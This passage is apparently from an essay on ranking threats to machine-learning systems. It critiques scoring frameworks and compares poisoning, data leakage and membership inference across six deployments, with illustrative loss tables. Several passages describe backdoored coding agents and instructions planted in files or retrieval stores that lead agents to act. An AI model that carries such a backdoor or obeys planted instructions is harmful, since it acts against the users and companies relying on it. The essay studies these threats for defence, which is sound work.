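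The same problem arises with defences. Shapira and colleagues show how to update FRAME's scores after an owner retrains a model to resist manipulated inputs. They multiply the old score for such an attack by its success rate against retrained models, and leave the scores for privacy attacks unchanged. A hospital that removes outliers to stop poisoning can't assume that its privacy scores will stay the same, because removing outliers may make the remaining patients' records easier to detect.

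The update also seems to count the success rate twice. The original score already includes it, so if retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 30%, the score should fall by 40%, but multiplying it by 0.3 lowers it by 70%.

The number of papers about an attack is no better a guide to how often it happens than the number of reported incidents, because it depends on what is easy and interesting to study. FRAME doesn't use paper counts as frequencies, but its success rates come from published attacks, and papers about failed attacks are rarer. Researchers also often give the attacker advantages that an outsider lacks, such as a decision threshold chosen by knowing which records were in the training data.

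Huwyler puts membership inference, model inversion and leaked personal data in one privacy domain. Learning that someone's data is in a dataset usually reveals much less than a leaked medical record does, so a single privacy score that averaged the two threats would be too low for the leaked record and too high for membership inference.

Separate scores also help an assessor choose a defence. A hospital that knows only that its "privacy risk" is high might train its next model with differential privacy while every employee can still read every file in its retrieval store. FRAME avoids part of this problem because it separates the harm of an attacker learning that a record was in the training data from the harm of the attacker obtaining the data itself.

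### Why a rough scale can still help

Defenders of scoring can reply that organisations have to set priorities anyway. Without a common scale, they may deal with whichever attack was in the news or has the most persuasive advocate. Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME for people who know their own system but not the research on attacks. Huwyler wants engineers, lawyers and board members to be able to discuss the same risk, which they can't easily do if one group talks about gradients and another about liability.

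Much of the benefit of risk scoring comes from answering the questions. A system owner who has to say who can alter the training data, how often the model retrains and what it returns to users may find a route of attack that nobody had considered. The rules that score impossible attacks as zero are also useful, because they depend on facts about the system rather than on the number someone assigned to "medium".

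This is a good argument for using scores for a first rough sorting of threats. A large gap, such as the one between 7.0 for backdoor poisoning of the traffic system and 3.4 for an attack that slows it down, is a reasonable basis for deciding what to examine first. The email filter's top two attacks scored 7.48 and 6.87, and nothing in FRAME's test suggests that such a small difference is meaningful. An assessor can check whether a ranking is robust by repeating the calculation with different numbers assigned to the same answers. If the order changes, the assessor should treat the threats as tied and look for better evidence.

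The argument is weaker for decisions that depend on the size of the number, such as how much money to hold in reserve or whether a model is safe enough to release. Huwyler agrees that rating risks in words or colours gives arbitrary and inconsistent results, and recommends estimating frequencies and losses instead. But for poisoning and membership inference, those estimates would mostly be expert guesses. Ranges would at least show a board how uncertain the estimates are, which a single score such as 6.222 does not.

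## Weighting the threats for particular deployments

An assessor can first rank the threats to a system using a few facts about it, and needs numbers mainly when two threats rank close together.

### A procedure

1. For each stage of the data pipeline, list who can write to the data and who can read it or query the model.
2. Ask whether a record's presence in the data is itself sensitive.
3. Ask whether the system gives advice or takes actions.
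4. Ask how soon someone would notice the damage, and how much of it they could undo.
5. Estimate the likelihood and harm of each threat as ranges, with existing controls in place.

*Access.* The list of people with access should include suppliers and partners as well as staff. Anyone who can both contribute training data and access the trained model, such as a partner hospital that supplies scans and receives the finished model, deserves particular attention, because poisoning can make other people's records easier to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises medical device manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter or drop the data sent over it. An assessor who follows this advice can't rule out a threat just because the model runs inside a hospital.

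*Sensitive membership.* Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is usually a weak threat. They count it as a real one only under five conditions:

- The training data would let an attacker learn something sensitive.
- The model isn't overfitted.
- It is accurate enough that someone would deploy it.
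- At least 95% of the attacker's flags are right when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack doesn't take too much computation.

To meet the accuracy condition, an attack must flag members at 171 times the rate at which it flags non-members, so one that finds 5% of members can wrongly flag only 0.03% of non-members.

The condition about the data is also hard to meet. Suppose an attacker finds that a record with Alice's age, sex and postcode was in the training set. Unless the dataset covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details. If it does cover everyone, Alice's membership is not secret. This argument works well for datasets that mix many kinds of people, but it is much weaker when everyone in the data shares the same secret, which Jebreel and colleagues treat as a separate route to harm. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*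 (2025) gives the example of a hospital model trained only on diabetic patients, and describes an attack that needs only part of a patient's record.

*Advice or actions.* The FDA notes that a simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but the same thermometer needs many more in a safety-critical control loop. An AI system's security needs also depend on how it is used. A person can reject its advice only if they have the time and knowledge to do so. A model that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans is closer to taking an action, because the radiologist doesn't see the scans at the bottom of the list.

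*Time to discovery.* According to *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), an attacker who uses stolen login details on a hospital's ordinary computers causes a data breach. If the attacker uses them on the platform that manages the hospital's models, diagnostic advice may become slightly worse, which is much harder to notice. Another AI system can't reliably detect the poisoning. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents analysed poisoned scientific datasets, and no combination of agent and prompt detected the poisoning in more than 14.0% of cases. When the agents found something odd, they attributed it to poor methods.

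*Ranges.* The expected loss from a threat is

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{harm per success}$$

For each threat, the assessor multiplies the low estimates together and then the high ones to get a range. If the ranges for two threats don't overlap, their order is stable. If they do, the assessor can calculate where the order changes and look for evidence on that point.

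Existing controls can change how threats rank, so the estimates have to include them. When Shapira and colleagues assessed a system that scores product reviews, manipulated reviews ranked first at 5.98, and an attack that slows the system down scored 2.85. Retraining the model to resist manipulation lowered the score for manipulated reviews to 1.80. Their update counts the success rate twice, as described earlier. Correcting this would give a score between 1.8 and 3.0, so the ranking would probably still change. The system's owners also considered slowdowns less serious because users or administrators would soon notice them.

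### Six deployments

For a *diagnostic model trained on one clinic's patients* and used only by its staff, poisoning ranks first, narrowly ahead of theft of the training data. Few people can alter the images or labels, but a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient, and the clinic may not notice a pattern of errors for months. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports that guidance from a coalition of more than 400 health-care organisations lists model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices that need dedicated defences. This supports ranking poisoning high. Membership inference comes last, because learning that someone visited a general clinic reveals little. It could overtake poisoning if every patient in the data shared a sensitive diagnosis and outsiders could test the model.

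A *public chatbot pretrained on the web* has far more potential attackers, since anyone can publish a page, and far more users who might believe a planted claim, so poisoning ranks first. Leakage ranks second, mostly because of copyrighted books and personal details that appear in many places online. Membership inference ranks last because most of the pages are already public and even a strong test is poor at telling which ones were in the training data. If the operator stores identifiable conversations, leakage moves to first place, because one badly configured database can expose private chats without any attack on the model, as happened at DeepSeek.

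In a *company assistant with a retrieval store*, leakage ranks first because the store contains whole documents and a single permission error can reveal them in reply to an ordinary question. Planted documents come second, and testing whether the store contains a particular document comes third. Planted documents move to first if the search enforces permissions reliably but the store indexes material from outsiders, such as suppliers' files or incoming email. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) warns of the risk of planted documents for medical assistants that retrieve text from external sources.

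Poisoning is the main threat to a *coding agent that runs commands*, whether the poison is in the training data or in a file the agent reads, because the agent can act before anyone has read its output. Leakage of passwords and source code through prompts and logs comes second, and membership inference is a distant third. Leakage would come first if the agent worked in an isolated environment without access to secrets and a person had to approve its risky commands.

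A *spam or fraud filter retrained on user data* is most exposed to poisoning because attackers can send it examples, see which ones get through and try again. They also have an obvious motive, as the attempts to retrain Gmail's filter showed. Leakage comes second, since emails and payments are private, and membership inference third. If the filter learned only from messages that staff had checked, leakage would come first. Shapira and colleagues' assessment of an email filter ranked privacy attacks above poisoning, but an assessor shouldn't copy that order for a filter that handles less personal data.

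For *openly released weights fine-tuned on private records*, leakage comes first and membership inference second. Anyone can query the model without limit and compare it with the public original, and the developer can't recall the copies. Poisoning is third if the developer controls the fine-tuning records, although a backdoor in the original model could survive fine-tuning. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tests Llemr, an open-source model of this kind, with de-identified health records. Removing names makes a leaked passage less harmful, but someone who already holds a patient's record can still test whether it was in the fine-tuning data. Differential privacy with a small ε for each patient would lower both privacy threats enough to put poisoning first.

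| Deployment | Ranking | Deciding reason | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic's diagnostic model | Poisoning, leakage, membership inference | Wrong diagnoses can injure patients and stay unnoticed | Outsiders can test a model whose patients all share a sensitive diagnosis |
| Public chatbot | Poisoning, leakage, membership inference | Anyone can write to the web, and most of the data is public | The operator stores identifiable conversations |
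| Company assistant | Leakage, poisoning, membership inference | The store contains whole documents | Permissions work, but outsiders can add documents |
| Coding agent | Poisoning, leakage, membership inference | The agent acts before anyone checks | Isolation from secrets, and approval of risky commands |
| Spam or fraud filter | Poisoning, leakage, membership inference | Attackers can supply training data and see the effect | Only examples that staff have checked enter training |
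| Released weights, private records | Leakage, membership inference, poisoning | Nobody can recall the weights | Strong differential privacy for each patient |

### The clinic model in numbers

Suppose a general clinic has trained a classifier on X-rays of 5,000 patients and keeps a copy of the training data on a server. The figures in this table are illustrative. Harm includes injury and distress to patients as well as the clinic's costs.

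| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $1 million to $20 million | $1,000 to $200,000 |
| Theft of the training copy | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 | $500,000 to $2.5 million | $2,500 to $125,000 |
| Membership inference | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1,500 to $7,500 | $0.15 to $7.50 |

The estimate for theft assumes $100 to $500 of harm per patient. For membership inference, the attacker has X-rays of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. As in an earlier example, the test flags 15 people, 5 of them correctly. The estimate counts each flag as equal in harm to a stolen record, which is probably too high. The table omits reconstruction from the classifier because someone with enough records to attempt it has already stolen most of the data.

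Membership inference ranks last throughout, since its high estimate is less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate for either of the other threats. The order of poisoning and theft depends on the estimates used. If theft has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and would cost $1.25 million, its expected loss is $25,000 a year. Poisoning that would cost $5 million ranks above it only if its yearly chance is greater than 1 in 200. The clinic can't easily measure that chance, but it can find out how soon its specialists would notice a rise in missed findings, which would narrow the estimate of harm.

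Now suppose that all 5,000 patients have HIV and the clinic publishes the model's weights. A chest X-ray doesn't normally reveal that someone has HIV, but membership in this dataset would. An insurer that held the same X-rays could test whether its applicants were in the dataset. If the harm is $5,000 to $100,000 for each person flagged or exposed, and the yearly chance of a membership attack is 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the expected loss from membership inference rises to between $750 and $300,000, about the same as from poisoning.

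However, the training copy also becomes more sensitive. A thief would learn the diagnoses of all 5,000 patients without error, and the expected loss from theft rises to between $125,000 and $25 million. The clinic should therefore delete or secure that copy before paying for a more private training method. Membership inference could rank first among the threats only after the copy is deleted.

The clinic can get an early warning of membership inference risk by comparing the model's accuracy on training patients with its accuracy on new ones. Even if the gap is small, an attacker may easily tell that an unusual patient was in the training data.

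### The coding agent in numbers

Suppose a software company runs coding agents on its developers' computers, which gives the agents access to passwords and customer data. It could isolate the agents by removing that access, limiting their permissions and requiring approval for risky commands. The next table, also illustrative, compares the expected annual loss with and without isolation.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm without isolation | Expected loss without isolation | Harm with isolation | Expected loss with isolation |
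|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from training data | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 | $2 million to $200 million | $200 to $4 million | $10,000 to $2 million | $1 to $40,000 |
| Planted instructions in a file | 1 in 20 to nearly certain | $20,000 to $5 million | $1,000 to $5 million | $2,000 to $50,000 | $100 to $50,000 |
| Secrets leaked through logs | 1 in 50 to 1 in 5 | $20,000 to $1 million | $400 to $200,000 | Unchanged | $400 to $200,000 |
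| Membership inference | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $100 to $10,000 | $0.01 to $100 | Unchanged | $0.01 to $100 |

Without isolation, either kind of poisoning could cost millions of dollars a year, although leakage ranks above the backdoor on the low estimates. With isolation, leakage ranks first on both the low and high estimates. Membership inference matters little in either case, because its expected loss is at most $100 a year.

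The estimate for the backdoor varies most because nobody knows how likely a commercial model is to contain one. If a backdoor would cost $20 million, its expected yearly cost exceeds the high estimate for leakage once its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 100. Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of up to 92.7%, but that rate can't be used to estimate this chance because it applies to a model already known to be poisoned and to prompts that contain the trigger.

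Isolation also doesn't remove all the harm from a backdoor. Hu and colleagues taught their agents one fixed command and leave open whether poisoning could teach an agent to insert subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. An agent could write such a flaw inside its isolated environment, and a developer would then install the finished program for customers. The company would need to review the code as well as the commands.

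### Expected loss, worst cases and minimum protections

Supporters of *expected loss* argue that an organisation with a limited budget should spend it where it prevents the most harm. The method also lets others challenge each assumption separately. The general clinic would protect its training copy and check its labels, but it wouldn't give up any diagnostic accuracy to prevent a loss of at most $7.50 a year.

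Expected loss doesn't settle whether to isolate the coding agent. If isolation costs $100,000 a year, it saves about $1,100 a year on the low estimates and $8.9 million on the high ones. A company that trusts the low estimates would leave the agents as they are. Averaging the two would produce a definite recommendation, but one based almost entirely on the high estimate, which is mostly a guess.

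*Worst-case planning* doesn't rely on such a guess. The FDA says nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling. Its non-binding guidance recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder assessment. The FDA also warns that a weakness a tester can exploit will probably become easier for real attackers to exploit over the device's lifetime.

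A worst-case planner would isolate the coding agent regardless of the estimated chance of a backdoor and require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as payments. At the clinic, the planner would assume someone has altered part of the training data. A specialist would read every scan independently, a separate team would label a set of test images, and the clinic would keep an earlier version of the model ready.

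It is hard to decide which worst cases to plan for. Nobody can prove that a supplier's model has no backdoor, so a planner who demanded proof could never use a supplier's model. It is more practical to limit what a backdoored agent could do. Controls can also cause harm, and the FDA asks manufacturers to check that a security control doesn't create a safety risk. A privacy defence that makes a diagnostic model miss more tumours could fail that check.

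Supporters of *minimum protections* object that both methods can sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many others. Suppose publishing the HIV clinic's model would improve diagnoses elsewhere, a benefit worth $1 million a year. The expected loss from membership inference is at most $300,000, so an expected-loss calculation favours publication. A worst-case planner might also accept it, because the largest harm in the illustration is $1.5 million and affects 15 people. Supporters of minimum protections would oppose publication unless the clinic first made the risk very low for every patient or got each patient's consent. The patients would bear the risk while strangers received most of the benefit, and nobody could withdraw the model if the estimate proved wrong.

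Under the test proposed in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, a model fails if any prompt that reveals membership also identifies one person, however well the model protects everyone else. The result still depends on which prompts the assessor tries.

The minimum level of protection is also hard to set. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) cites the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard to support measuring how many members an attacker can identify with few false alarms. Jebreel and colleagues cite the same law for the opposite purpose, arguing that an attack which needs as much computation as training the original model is disproportionate. They class any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. Their argument is persuasive for a large language model but less so for a clinic's classifier,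 which may train in a few hours on one graphics card. An insurer attacking that classifier could afford to train dozens of reference models.

The methods also call for different membership tests. An expected-loss estimate should be based on what an outsider could achieve, which Chen and colleagues call attack mode. A worst-case planner would use their audit mode, in which the tester knows the true members. Audit mode is the safer choice for setting a minimum level of protection, but a model that fails it may still be hard for a real attacker to exploit.

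For the coding agent, minimum protections mainly cover the company's customers, whose data the agent can reach. The company would have to keep the agent away from customer records unless the task required them, no matter how much time wider access would save its developers. This leads to much the same isolation as worst-case planning, but for a different reason.

An organisation could set minimum protections first and use expected loss to choose among the options that meet them. It would then have to decide who should bear any harm the protection causes. If the HIV clinic trains with strong differential privacy, its current patients' data is less likely to be exposed, but the model will be less accurate and may later misdiagnose some of them. Patients with unusual conditions could be affected most.
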